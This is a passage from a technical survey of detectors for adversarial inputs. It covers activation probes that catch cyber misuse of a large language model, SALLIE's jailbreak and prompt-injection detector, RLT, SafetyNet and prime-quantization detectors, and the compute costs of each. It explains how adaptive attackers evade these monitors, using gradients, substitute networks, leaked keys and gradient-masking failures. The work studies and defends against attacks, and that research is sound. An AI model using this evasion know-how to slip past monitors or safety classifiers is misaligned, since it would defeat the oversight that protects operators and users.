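Operation counts leave out the work of moving activations to the probe from the software that serves the model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured this for a probe that detects attempts to use a language model for hacking. The model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters, and the probe has about 350,000. The probe carries a small memory from token to token, so each score reflects the conversation so far.

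With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the service's tokens per second by 0.6%, but this figure excludes the additional graphics card the probe ran on. If eight cards served the model, a ninth would add 12.5% to the hardware, although one card could perhaps run probes for several copies of the model. At this scale, whether the probe needs its own card can matter more than how many operations it performs.

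With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe, because the same kind of automated judge labelled both the test passages and the more than one million passages used to train the probe. Still, it shows that a probe need not be weaker than a separate model. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks tailored to Beam. The attacks' success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when those the probe flagged by the end of the answer were counted as blocked.

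Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Neither company's results test this directly, because Anthropic's red-teamers worked through an online interface and the attacks replayed on Beam were not aimed at its probe. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute gradients through both the classifier and the detector. The best test of a gradient-free detector against such an attacker comes from image classification.

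### RLT: looking for layers that don't fit together

A small change to an image alters the activations in every layer of a network. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that an adversarial change grows suddenly at one or a few layers, while a harmless change grows more evenly.

They checked this by comparing original images with altered copies. For each layer, they measured the average squared change per activation and divided it by the figure for the previous layer. They used cropped, flipped and slightly noisy images to set a limit on this growth. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, 87.5% of adversarial images exceeded the limit at one or more layers, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total growth.

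A deployed detector has no original image to compare with, so it has to detect the jump indirectly. Yun and colleagues' detector, RLT, does this in two ways.

**Recovery testing** checks whether the early layers match the last one. The designers train a small network for each earlier layer to reconstruct that layer's activations from those of the last layer, using only ordinary images. If an attacked picture of a cat ends up with last-layer activations typical of a ship, the reconstructions should look like a ship's early activations and differ from the real ones. With reconstruction errors e₁ to e_m for m layers, the score is

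RT = (ln m − H) × ln(average error).

H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax converts them to shares that sum to 1. It equals ln m when all errors are the same and falls towards zero when one layer's error is much larger than the rest. Four errors of 1 give a score of 0. If one of them rises to 5, the first factor becomes 1.12, the average error becomes 2, and the score is 0.78. The score is therefore high when the errors are both large and concentrated in a few layers.

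**Logit-layer testing** covers the final step from the last activations to the class scores, also called logits, which recovery testing can't check because no later layer exists to reconstruct them from. It applies a few learned transformations to the image and classifies each transformed copy. Training adjusts the transformations until they shift an ordinary image's intermediate activations without disturbing its prediction. For each copy, the detector calculates

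ln(output entropy × change in prediction) − ln(change in activations),

and it averages the results over the copies. The entropy is that of the original image's class probabilities, which is higher near a decision boundary. The change in prediction is the squared distance between the copy's probabilities and a vector with 1 for the original label and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, a copy that keeps 99% on the label gives a change of 0.0002, while one that keeps only 40% gives 0.72. If the other terms are equal, the second score is higher by ln 3,600, or about 8.2.

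**Fusion** puts the two scores on a common scale. The detector finds what percentage of ordinary images score lower on each test, converts that percentage into the matching value of a standard normal distribution, and adds the squares:

RLT = (normalised RT)² + (normalised LT)².

An image at the 50th percentile on the first test and the 99.9th on the second gets a total of 0² + 3.09² ≈ 9.5, while ordinary images average about 2. Because the values are squared, an unusually low score on either test raises the total as much as an equally unusual high one.

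### How well RLT works, and what it takes

The table gives AUCs against attacks not designed to evade the detector. BEYOND is a gradient-free detector that uses a large second network to compare an image with altered copies of it. The last column gives results for the detector by Yu and colleagues described earlier, which counts the gradient steps needed to reach a different label. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, and Square Attack uses only the classifier's outputs.

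| Dataset and attack | Recovery testing | Logit-layer testing | RLT | BEYOND | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.960 | 0.993 | 0.958 |
| ImageNet, fast gradient sign | 0.943 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.726 |
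| ImageNet, PGD | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.808 |

RLT matched or beat the gradient-based detector in every row, and it didn't need adversarial examples for training. Fusion usually helps, but in the last row RLT did worse than either of its parts alone.

The AUCs probably overstate how well RLT detects attacks. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, RLT caught 88.9% of AutoAttack examples at a 5% false positive rate and 93.9% at a 50% rate. A detector that misses 6% of attacks at a 50% false positive rate can't have an AUC above 0.97, so the AUC of 1.000 must have been measured under different conditions. Against the fast gradient sign method, RLT caught only 58% of examples at a 1% false positive rate.

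Yun and colleagues also compared the computation and storage that four detectors need with ResNet-110, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1.73 million parameters. The other two detectors are Mao, which relies on a large self-supervised model, and LNG, which links each input to similar stored examples.

| Detector | Billions of operations | Millions of parameters | Parameters relative to classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
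| Mao | 5.25 | 38.12 | 22.0× |
| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.62 | 11.9× |
| RLT | 0.491 | 2.59 | 1.5× |
| LNG | 0.286 | 8.33 | 4.8× |

RLT needs little computation compared with competing methods, but the amount isn't negligible. One forward pass through ResNet-110 takes about 0.25 billion multiplications, summed over its layers. If the paper counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, as is common, RLT takes about 2F, as much as an exact input gradient.

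Logit-layer testing accounts for most of this, because each transformed copy needs its own forward pass. One copy worked about as well as four in Yun and colleagues' tests, so a designer can keep the number low. The copies can also run in parallel with the original. Recovery testing needs no copies, and its small networks add only about 1% to the classifier's arithmetic. But it has to store the activations it will check until the last layer has finished, which loses some of the memory advantage of a forward-only system.

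The recovery networks can often be much smaller. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, cutting them from 5.2 million parameters to 74,000 lowered the AUC against PGD only from 0.998 to 0.996. But with MobileNet, a classifier designed for phones, a comparable cut lowered the AUC from 0.974 to 0.877.

An operator also has to calibrate RLT on images like those it will process. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary images, RLT flagged 5.6% of new images from the same source, but 35% of noisy ones and 79% of coarsely pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold for each of these two kinds of image brought both rates back to about 5%.

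### When the attacker knows about RLT

Yun and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the detector, and allowed it to change each colour value by up to 8/255. They measured system robustness, which counts a defence as successful if the classifier still gives the right answer or the detector flags the image.

At a 5% false positive rate, RLT's system robustness was between 20.7% and 23.4%, so more than three quarters of the attacks succeeded. Raising the false positive rate to 25% increased robustness to between 44% and 54%. Two other gradient-free detectors reached about 19% at that rate. Avoiding gradients in the detector does not stop an attacker from using them, because the recovery networks and transformations are differentiable and an attacker can approximate the steps that aren't.

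RLT made the attack harder. On successful PGD examples, the changes that increase the classification error and those that lower the recovery score pointed in opposing directions 99.8% of the time, so the attacker has to trade one goal against the other. But this conflict was too weak to protect an ordinary classifier, because tiny changes are more than enough to fool it.

With an adversarially trained classifier, one that has learned from attacked images, system robustness rose to about 93% at the same 5% false positive rate. Much of this gain comes from the classifier, since BEYOND also rose from 19% to 93% when paired with one, at a 25% false positive rate. RLT's contribution is clearer in a different set of tests, where three adversarially trained classifiers resisted 7%, 13% and 56% of attacks on their own, and 77%, 75% and 83% with RLT. A designer who expects informed attackers should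 therefore treat RLT as an addition to a robust classifier, and count the computation needed for adversarial training.

### Comparing activations with stored examples

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses a different method for models that read both text and images. It detects jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in outside content to take over a model. The detector runs the model once on the input, without generating an answer, and takes the activations at the last token. For each layer in a range, it finds the most similar stored examples and calculates the share that are malicious. The score is the average share across those layers.

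With Phi-3.5, a small vision-language model from Microsoft, SALLIE reached an F1 score of 0.87 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). It caught all 646 visual attacks but missed 39% of textual jailbreaks. Azov and colleagues set its thresholds to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on validation data, but the rate on the test images was 11%. With Google's Gemma-3, SALLIE missed all 140 attacks from one source.

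For a 1,000-token text, running the model and scoring the activations took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, depending on the model. JailGuard, which compares the model's answers to eight altered versions of the input, took about 12.9 seconds, though on different serving software. But for images on Gemma-3, searching the stored examples alone took about one second. Azov and colleagues reduced this to less than 0.05 seconds, with nearly the same accuracy, by compressing each layer's activations to 64 numbers.

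### Running the network again instead of backward

Noise-based detectors need only a network's outputs, so they suit systems whose internals an operator can't access, but each noisy copy of the input requires another forward pass.

*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector called PERT, which expresses an image as a sum of 3,072 patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training images. PERT adds random noise to the 1,000 patterns that vary least, where earlier work had found most adversarial changes, and classifies the result. It repeats this up to 25 times and flags the image as adversarial as soon as the label changes.

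An ordinary image normally keeps its label, so PERT has to classify all 25 copies before accepting it. Yadav and colleagues report an average of 13 to 15 copies per image, but half of their test images were adversarial. On a service where nearly all inputs are harmless, the average would be close to 25 and the total close to 26F.

Their adaptive version, APERT, also measures how much the class probabilities shift. After each copy, it updates a running suspicion score and stops once the score passes an upper or lower threshold. The thresholds differ between the rows below because Yadav and colleagues tuned them for each attack.

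| Attack | Copies per ordinary image: PERT | APERT | Attacks detected: PERT | APERT | False positives: PERT | APERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 25 | 2.4 | 97.1% | 98.1% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| L-BFGS (an early small-change attack) | 25 | 3.4 | 96.3% | 94.4% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fast gradient sign | 25 | 3.0 | 79.3% | 87.6% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| PGD | 25 | 3.0 | 84.0% | 84.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

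Stopping early cut the running time from 4.1–4.8 seconds per image to 0.6–0.7, with little effect on accuracy. Even so, APERT takes 3.4F to 4.4F for an ordinary image, about twice as much computation as an exact input gradient. It also has to process the copies one after another, because it checks after each one whether to continue. PERT could run its 25 copies in parallel, but it would then have to process all 25 for every image.

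### Ptolemy: little arithmetic, much waiting

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) is the clearest example of a detector that uses no gradients and adds only a modest amount of arithmetic, yet still has significant overhead. It records which neurons contributed most to an answer and compares this activation path with the usual one for the predicted class.

The detector starts from the output neuron of the predicted class. It ranks the inputs to that neuron by contribution and keeps the fewest that together supply at least a chosen share of its value. If a neuron's value of 10 comes from contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the share is 50%, the detector keeps the first two. It repeats this for each neuron it has kept, back to the first layer, and the kept neurons form the input's path. Beforehand, the designers combine the paths of correctly classified training images into a reference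 path for each class. The detector flags the input if its path overlaps too little with the predicted class's reference path.

On AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, tracing the path adds at most 30% to the arithmetic, because fewer than 5% of the neurons are important. But in software, detection took 15.4 times as long as inference on AlexNet and 50.7 times as long on ResNet50, a 50-layer network. Chips multiply matrices efficiently in parallel, but ranking and adding up contributions is much harder to parallelize. The basic method also stores every contribution, which multiplies memory use by between 9 and 420. Tracing the path requires no derivatives, but like a backward pass, it can start only after the output is computed, and it involves keeping intermediate results and working back through the layers.

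Gan and colleagues then designed a chip and simulated four versions of the detector on it. The chip has circuits for sorting contributions and building paths, which add 5.2% to its area.

| Version | Total time on AlexNet (inference = 1) | Total time on ResNet18 (inference = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, ranking all contributions | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Backward, ranking only in the later half of the network | 1.7 | 47.3 |
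| Backward, with a fixed threshold instead of ranking | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Forward, with a fixed threshold | 1.02 | 2.1 |

The special hardware saved little when running the full method. The large savings came from changing the algorithm. A fixed threshold avoids the sorting and needs only one stored bit per contribution. The forward version also selects important neurons in one layer while the next layer is running. This hides most of the delay, but the extra work still uses energy, and total energy use on AlexNet rose by 16%. The forward version was also less accurate, with an AUC on AlexNet 0.03 below that of an earlier path-based detector, while the backward versions scored up to 0.02 above that detector.

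The 2% figure for AlexNet also depends on the network being shallow. On ResNet18, which has 18 layers and a higher proportion of important neurons, the same version took 2.1 times as long as inference, roughly as long as computing an input gradient would take. As with gradients, stopping early saves time. On AlexNet, tracing the path back through only the last three layers gave almost the same accuracy as tracing all eight, and cut the total time of the full ranking method from 12.3 times that of inference to about 1.1 times.

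## The case for hiding gradients from the attacker

The fixed threshold that made Ptolemy faster has no useful derivative. A neuron's contribution is either above or below the threshold, and a small change to the input usually leaves it on the same side. Some designers consider this an advantage because attackers also need derivatives.

An attacker who knows about a detector has to fool both the detector and the classifier, and gradients show which changes to the input do both. The earlier linear example showed that such changes are far more effective than random ones. An attacker with only the classifier's gradient can still work out how to fool the classifier, but has to guess how to get past the detector. A detector with no usable gradient should therefore be harder to evade, even for someone who knows exactly how it works.

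This argument for gradient masking is about the search for adversarial examples, and it doesn't imply that fewer of them exist.

### Three ways to break a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of gradient masking, which it calls obfuscated gradients because they result from the defence's design.

One way to hide gradients is to add a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding to one decimal place. The derivative of rounding is zero except at the jumps, so it doesn't show that the output still responds to the input. For example, rounding turns 0.54 into 0.5 and 0.56 into 0.6, so a change of 0.02 in the input changes the output by 0.1, five times as much as without rounding. As the input rises from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1, so the average slope is the same as without rounding.

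Randomness can also hide gradients. If a defence randomly resizes each image or switches off random neurons, a gradient from one run reflects that run's random choices. Suppose the slope for one pixel is +1 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40%. On average, raising the pixel's value increases the output, but a single run gives the wrong sign 40% of the time.

Gradients can also vanish or explode in very long computations, for example when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output back in. They are then of little use for choosing a direction in which to change the input. This happens because the chain rule multiplies one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.8 give about 0.0000000002, and a hundred factors of 1.2 give about 80 million.

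Masking can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that classify marks on ballots and found that some gradients came out as exactly zero. The trained networks' probabilities were so close to 1 and 0 that the computer rounded them to those values. The earlier gradient formula for two classes contains the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin between the class scores. This factor rounds to zero once m passes about 104 with 32-bit numbers, or about 17 with 16-bit numbers. An attack that follows gradients can't make progress when they are zero, so the network looks robust, but the paper showed that a modified attack can overcome the problem.

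### Why economical components hide gradients

Many components that reduce a detector's running cost also break its gradient.

| Component | How it saves computation or memory | What happens to the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to a few levels | Small numbers need less memory and simpler circuits | Zero between jumps |
| Threshold | One comparison produces one stored bit | Zero except at the threshold |
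| Vote among nearest stored examples | No backward pass, and short codes can replace full activations | Zero until a neighbour changes |
| Decision tree | Ten comparisons can sort inputs into 1,024 groups | Zero within each group |
| 16-bit arithmetic | Half the memory of 32-bit arithmetic | Very small values become zero |

A designer who only wants to save computation can therefore end up with a detector with masked gradients. If gradient attacks then fail, the designer may mistake their failure for robustness. The same mistake can distort comparisons between detectors. When researchers test a threshold-based detector and a differentiable one with the same gradient attack, the threshold-based detector may score better only because the attack can't use its gradient.

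Masking gradients can also hide them from a detector that needs them. If an operator rounds every image to a few levels before the classifier, the exact input gradient is zero for ordinary and adversarial images alike, so a detector can't use its size to tell them apart. The operator could compute the gradient on a copy of the network without the rounding step, but an attacker who has the weights can build the same copy. If the rounding is instead applied to an earlier layer's activations, a detector can still use the last layer's parameter gradient, because that gradient doesn't pass through the rounding step.

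### SafetyNet

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, built an early detector that hides its gradient on purpose. They expected attacks to produce combinations of late activations that ordinary images don't produce. SafetyNet compares each activation in a late layer with a threshold and records a 0 or a 1 (a finer version uses four values). It then compares this code, c, with stored codes from ordinary and adversarial images:

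score = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b.

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the kind of stored image, αᵢ and b are learned, and σ sets how close a stored code must be to have any influence.

The thresholds have a derivative of zero, and a small σ makes the score flat as well. For codes of 0s and 1s, ‖c − cᵢ‖² is the number of positions in which two codes differ. If σ is 1 and the codes differ in 50 positions, the exponential is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Matching one more position is progress for the attacker, but it raises the exponential only to 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which barely changes the score.

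Lu and colleagues compared SafetyNet with a detector made from an ordinary neural network, which has a usable gradient. They also tried adding a confidence check, which rejects an image if the second most likely class has more than half the probability of the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of adversarial ImageNet images that fooled the classifier and escaped detection when the attacker aimed at both. The DeepFool attack stops just across the nearest decision boundary.

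| Attack | SafetyNet | Ordinary detector network | SafetyNet with confidence check | Ordinary network with confidence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest pixels | 25% | 71% | 23% | 53% |
| Smallest overall change | 26% | 36% | 15% | 27% |
| Fast gradient sign | 13% | 21% | 8% | 12% |
| DeepFool | 45% | 100% | 2% | 4% |

SafetyNet did better in every comparison on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, without the confidence check, it was far better against DeepFool (22% escaped detection, compared with 96%) but worse against the fast gradient sign method (7%, compared with 2%). The confidence check, which takes almost no computation and does not hide gradients, accounts for most of the protection against DeepFool on ImageNet. The check also rejected about 11% of ordinary images.

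In another experiment, SafetyNet protected a network that judges whether a photograph with depth measurements shows a real scene. Attackers with access to SafetyNet's internals got 3.7% of real scenes classified as fake without being detected, compared with 27.2% for attackers who had no access and made their examples on a different network. For fakes that passed as real, the rates were closer, at 16.3% with access and 17.2% for the best examples made without it.

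Access to gradients should never weaken an attack, because the attacker can ignore them. The most likely explanation for the direct attack's weaker result is that SafetyNet's gradients were misleading, though the examples from the other network may also have contained larger changes. Lu and colleagues knew that hiding the gradient doesn't protect ordinary networks, because an attacker can use a similar network's gradient almost as effectively, but they argued that SafetyNet was an exception.

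The attack in *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) later evaded SafetyNet in 98% of attempts on MNIST's handwritten digits, without access to the detector's parameters. The changes had an average size of 3.37, equivalent to altering each of the 784 pixels by 12% of the brightness range. Changes that large are usually visible, so the result is stronger evidence against hiding the gradient as a defence than against SafetyNet's ability to catch subtle attacks.

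### Prime quantization

A more recent detector combines rounding with a secret. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, round every colour value in an image to a prime number:

1. Multiply the value by a power of ten and drop the fraction. With two digits, 0.38 becomes 38.
2. Find the primes on either side, which are 37 and 41.
3. Round down to 37 if the secret bit for that position is 0, or up to 41 if it is 1.
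4. Divide by the same power of ten, which gives 0.37 or 0.41.

Each position has its own secret bit, so the key for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 bits. An attacker without the key doesn't know which way each value will go.

The detector compares the classifier's late activations for an image with the image's rounded pixels. An ordinary image has activations close to those of other images in its class, but its nearest neighbours by pixels come from a mixture of classes, because images with similar pixels often show different things. An attack moves the activations towards the wrong class while leaving the pixels almost unchanged, which disturbs the usual relationship between the two sets of neighbours.

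Activations and pixels are lists of different lengths, so the detector can't measure the distance between them directly. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances inside one set of points with those inside another:

GW² = min Σ πᵢⱼ πₖₗ (dᵢₖ − d′ⱼₗ)².

The distances d are between points in the first set, and the distances d′ are between points in the second. The weight πᵢⱼ is the share of the total that matches point i in the first set with point j in the second, and the minimum is over all ways of matching them. Suppose the first set has two points 1 apart and the second has two points 3 apart. With the best matching, half of the combined weight compares a distance of 1 with a distance of 3, so GW² is 0.5 × (1 − 3)² = 2. If both pairs were the same distance apart, GW² would be 0.

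The detector makes these comparisons twice, once for the eight nearest reference images and once for three cluster centres that summarise the ordinary training data. Each time, it computes one Gromov–Wasserstein distance for the positions, another for the class labels, and a measure of how much the two mixtures of labels differ. A classifier trained on ordinary and adversarial images uses the resulting six numbers to decide whether an image is adversarial.

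On balanced CIFAR-10 test sets, the detector was right 95–98% of the time for 12 of 13 attacks that didn't take it into account, and 86% of the time for blurred images. It took 0.12 seconds per image and about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. Comparing neighbourhoods probably takes most of that time, because the detector runs the classifier only once, which normally takes milliseconds on such a small image. Feature squeezing, which checks whether a smoothed copy changes the prediction, took 0.005 seconds, so a detector that hides its gradient can still take far more computation than a simple one. Kaul and colleagues recommend their detector where assurance matters more than very short delays.

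The primes may contribute less than the design suggests. Accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% as Kaul and colleagues raised the number of digits from three to eight. Neighbouring primes below 100 million are at most 220 apart, so with eight digits the rounding moves a value by less than a thousandth of one brightness step. The rounded image is then practically the original, so the detector must get its information from comparing activations with pixels. Another experiment suggests that the primes do matter, because accuracy fell from 94% to 62% when evenly spaced levels replaced them. The spacing of those levels could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't give it.

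### What the guarantees assume

Kaul and colleagues present their theory as the first to establish when detection must succeed. It starts with single pixels, where a change too small to reach the next prime should leave the rounded value unchanged. Since 38 is 1 away from 37 and 3 away from 41, the theory gives 0.38 a safe radius of 0.01.

This is slightly wrong as stated. Lowering 0.38 by 0.005 gives 0.375, which step 1 turns into 37. Since 37 is already prime, the result drops from 0.41 to 0.37 if the secret bit is 1. Shrinking every radius by one unit in the last digit fixes the error, but the guarantee still has little practical effect because, with four digits, the radius is at most 0.0018, and a single brightness step is 0.0039.

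The main theorem is that, with high probability, the Gromov–Wasserstein distances of attacked and ordinary images differ by at least a margin τ. If τ is positive and the detector estimates each distance to within τ/3, a suitable threshold separates the two kinds of image without error. But the theorem allows τ to be zero, and then it does not guarantee that the distances differ at all.

Kaul and colleagues argue that τ grows with the number of pixels and with the square of the attack's strength. Their assumption about attacks doesn't support this, because it sets an upper limit on how far an attack moves the activations on average, whereas a guaranteed gap requires a lower limit. The explicit bound in their appendix shrinks as the attack gets stronger. One supporting theorem also assumes that an attack leaves the image's nearest neighbours among the activations unchanged, although the detector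 relies on those neighbours changing.

The theory's probabilities are also based on random perturbations. An attacker can deliberately search for the rare perturbations that the theory leaves out, so we could infer little about attackers who know the detector even from a corrected version.

### How the adaptive test handled the rounding

Kaul and colleagues tested such attackers. In the main experiment, the attacker knew the design of the classifier and the detector but not the key. The attacker used PGD to look for images that raised the classifier's loss while keeping both the activations and the rounded pixels similar to those of the original, averaging over guesses at the key. The detector still caught 84–90% of the attacks on three datasets.

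How much the 84–90% result means depends on the rounding step. The exact derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so if PGD used it, the instruction to keep the rounded pixels similar had no effect on the search. The result would then show that PGD got stuck, and would be weak evidence of how many undetected adversarial images exist. The paper doesn't explain how derivatives passed through the rounding. The attacker also optimized for similarity to the original image instead of the obvious target, the detector's own score.

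A second experiment measured what happens when the attacker learns part of the key.

| Share of the key the attacker knows | Detection rate on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.7% |
| 25% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 76.2% |
| 75% | 65.3% |
| 100% | 55.2% |

Knowing more of the key helped the attacker, so some information about the rounding must have reached the attacker's search in this experiment. When the attacker knew the whole key, the detector still rounded every pixel, but its detection rate was close to chance. Rounding alone therefore provided very little protection, and most of it came from keeping the key secret.

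### What happened to earlier masked defences

The strongest evidence against masking comes from Athalye and colleagues, who examined nine defences from papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. All nine papers reported robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly under the conditions stated in each paper.

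| Defence | Source of masking | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of 0s and 1s | Thresholds | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Steps without derivatives, some of them random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a second network to clean the image | A very long computation | 46% | 9% |

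Most of the seven were methods for classifying attacked images correctly, so the study provides less evidence about detectors. The exception was LID, the detector that GraN's designers used for comparison. LID missed adversarial examples that fooled the classifier with high confidence, even when the attacker didn't know about LID.

The two defences that didn't rely on masking both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce either defence's reported robustness. They also found that masking can spoil this kind of training, because a designer who hides a gradient from attackers can't use it for training or testing either. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under the new attack, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The encoding had weakened the attacks that produced the training examples, so the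 network learned from poor ones.

A failed gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness. Among nine papers from one conference, seven groups of designers had such evidence and were wrong, though so few papers can't show that every defence that masks its gradients will fail.

### Secret keys, limited queries and attacks without gradients

Defenders can reply that a real attacker won't have everything these tests provide, such as the secret key. In well-designed encryption, someone who knows half of a 256-bit key still has 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try, so half the key is almost useless. With the prime-quantization key, however, each additional part that leaks makes evasion easier. The detector also uses the same bits for every image. The key may stay secret for a long time on a company's own servers, but an attacker who extracts the software from a phone, camera or car probably gets the whole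 key with it.

An operator can also limit the number of requests and return only the final answer. This makes some attacks impractical, such as estimating a full gradient by finite differences. Hiding the classifier's scores helps too. When Hashemi and colleagues gave their attacker those scores along with the detector's decisions, the attacker could craft adversarial examples that two attacks without the scores could not. But an attacker can prepare examples on another network without sending any requests, and such examples often did better against SafetyNet than the direct attack. Limits like these may slow attackers down, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

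Some designers respond by testing their detector with attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack. If these attacks also fail, a masked gradient can't be the reason. The test is informative only if the attack takes the detector into account. Kaul and colleagues report 97.6% accuracy against Square Attack, but that attack targeted only the classifier. Even a random search that takes the detector into account may fail because an image has too many possible changes to try. The earlier attacks on RLT were a harder test because they targeted both the detector and the classifier, and many succeeded.

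### Warning signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

- **One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.** More steps should help, so the longer search has probably got stuck.
- **Attacks without access to the network beat attacks with access.** SafetyNet's results for real scenes fit this pattern.
- **Attacks fail even with no limit on the change.** An attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed.
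- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Examples exist nearby, and the gradient doesn't lead to them.
- **Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.** A larger limit includes every change that a smaller one allows, so a sound attack should find more examples.

Researchers often treat the list as a test to pass. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) checks its defence for all five signs and reports that it passes. Masking is a serious concern in spiking networks because their units send all-or-nothing pulses, which have no useful derivative. *Fluently Lying* (2026), also on spiking networks, relies mainly on the finding that attacks with access did better than attacks without it, and leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

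A defence can pass the checklist and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five signs miss some cases, especially in defences that add random noise inside the network. An attack with a partly useful gradient can improve with more steps and larger changes, as the list requires, and still fail to find most of the adversarial examples.

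Other checks examine the gradient itself. *DRIFT* (2025) compared computed derivatives with slopes measured from small changes to the input and found that they differed by only about 0.001 to 0.01. A defense that rounds to one decimal place would also pass this check, because a step of 0.001 rarely crosses a jump between rounded values, so the measured slope is usually zero, like the derivative. *DRIFT* therefore also reports the size of the gradients, which had a median of 1.67 and were rarely close to zero.

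*Keep It Real* (2025) uses a more direct check on defences that compress an image before classifying it. One defence seemed robust, so the researchers replaced its gradient with random noise and reran the attack. The results were about the same, which means the original gradient had given the attack no useful direction.

Each of these checks can expose masking, but none can prove that it is absent. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on testing robustness, reports that no single procedure yet handles masking across fixed defences, random ones, models that combine text and images, and AI agents. Designers who build detectors from rounding, thresholds or stored examples still have to devise a separate attack for each design, so a component they may have chosen to save resources requires extra work.

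## Whether expensive gradients burden the attacker or the defender more

Some designers, including Li and colleagues, count computationally demanding or hidden gradients as protection because they make more work for attackers, but Athalye and colleagues do not. A detector that computes gradients also has to run on every harmless input, so the added computation may burden the operator more than the attacker.

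### Comparing the two bills

Suppose a service screens 10⁸ (100 million) inputs a day with a detector that adds 1F per input. The defender then pays an extra 10⁸F every day. An attacker with a copy of the network pays about 2F for each gradient step. A thorough search might take 1,000 steps and start again from 100 different points, which comes to

1,000 × 100 × 2F = 2 × 10⁵F,

or 0.2% of the defender's bill for one day. If the defence makes each step ten times as expensive, the attacker pays 2 × 10⁶F, which is still only 2%.

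For the earlier 7-billion-parameter model reading 1,000 tokens, F takes 0.14 seconds on one chip. The detector would need about 162 chips running continuously, while the attack would need one chip for a little under eight hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the defender pays about $7,800 a day and the attacker about $16 in total. If each step took ten times as much compute, the attack would cost about $160, which could deter a prankster but not someone who expects to earn thousands of dollars from it.

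A detector that needs more computation doesn't shift the balance much, because the cheap gradient principle also applies to its score. Suppose classifying and scoring an input takes 100F in total, as it can when the detector counts the gradient steps needed to reach a different label. If the score is differentiable, an attacker can compute its gradient for roughly 200F. The defender then uses an extra 99F on each of 10⁸ inputs, or 9.9 × 10⁹F, and the attacker uses 200F on each of 100,000 steps, or 2 × 10⁷F. Both amounts have grown about a hundredfold, so the attacker's share of the computation is still 0.2%.

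### When the balance reverses

The attacker has the advantage in this example because the service handles heavy traffic and the attacker needs only one success. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Defender's extra bill per day | Attacker's bill per day | Attacker's bill relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ inputs, one attack | 10⁸F | 2 × 10⁵F | 0.002 |
| Each attack step ten times as expensive | 10⁸F | 2 × 10⁶F | 0.02 |
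| 500 separate attacks | 10⁸F | 10⁸F | 1 |
| 10,000 inputs, one attack | 10⁴F | 2 × 10⁵F | 20 |

A door lock that checks a few hundred faces a day can use a computationally demanding detector because it processes so few inputs. A spammer who has to alter thousands of different pictures a day is in a weaker position than someone who needs to get one picture through, though the spammer would probably search less thoroughly for each picture. At 100 steps per picture, altering 100,000 pictures takes 2 × 10⁷F, or 20% of the large service's computation.

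Strict limits on queries can also reverse the balance, but only for attackers who have to learn from the service's answers.

### The Umeå thesis on attackers' computational advantage

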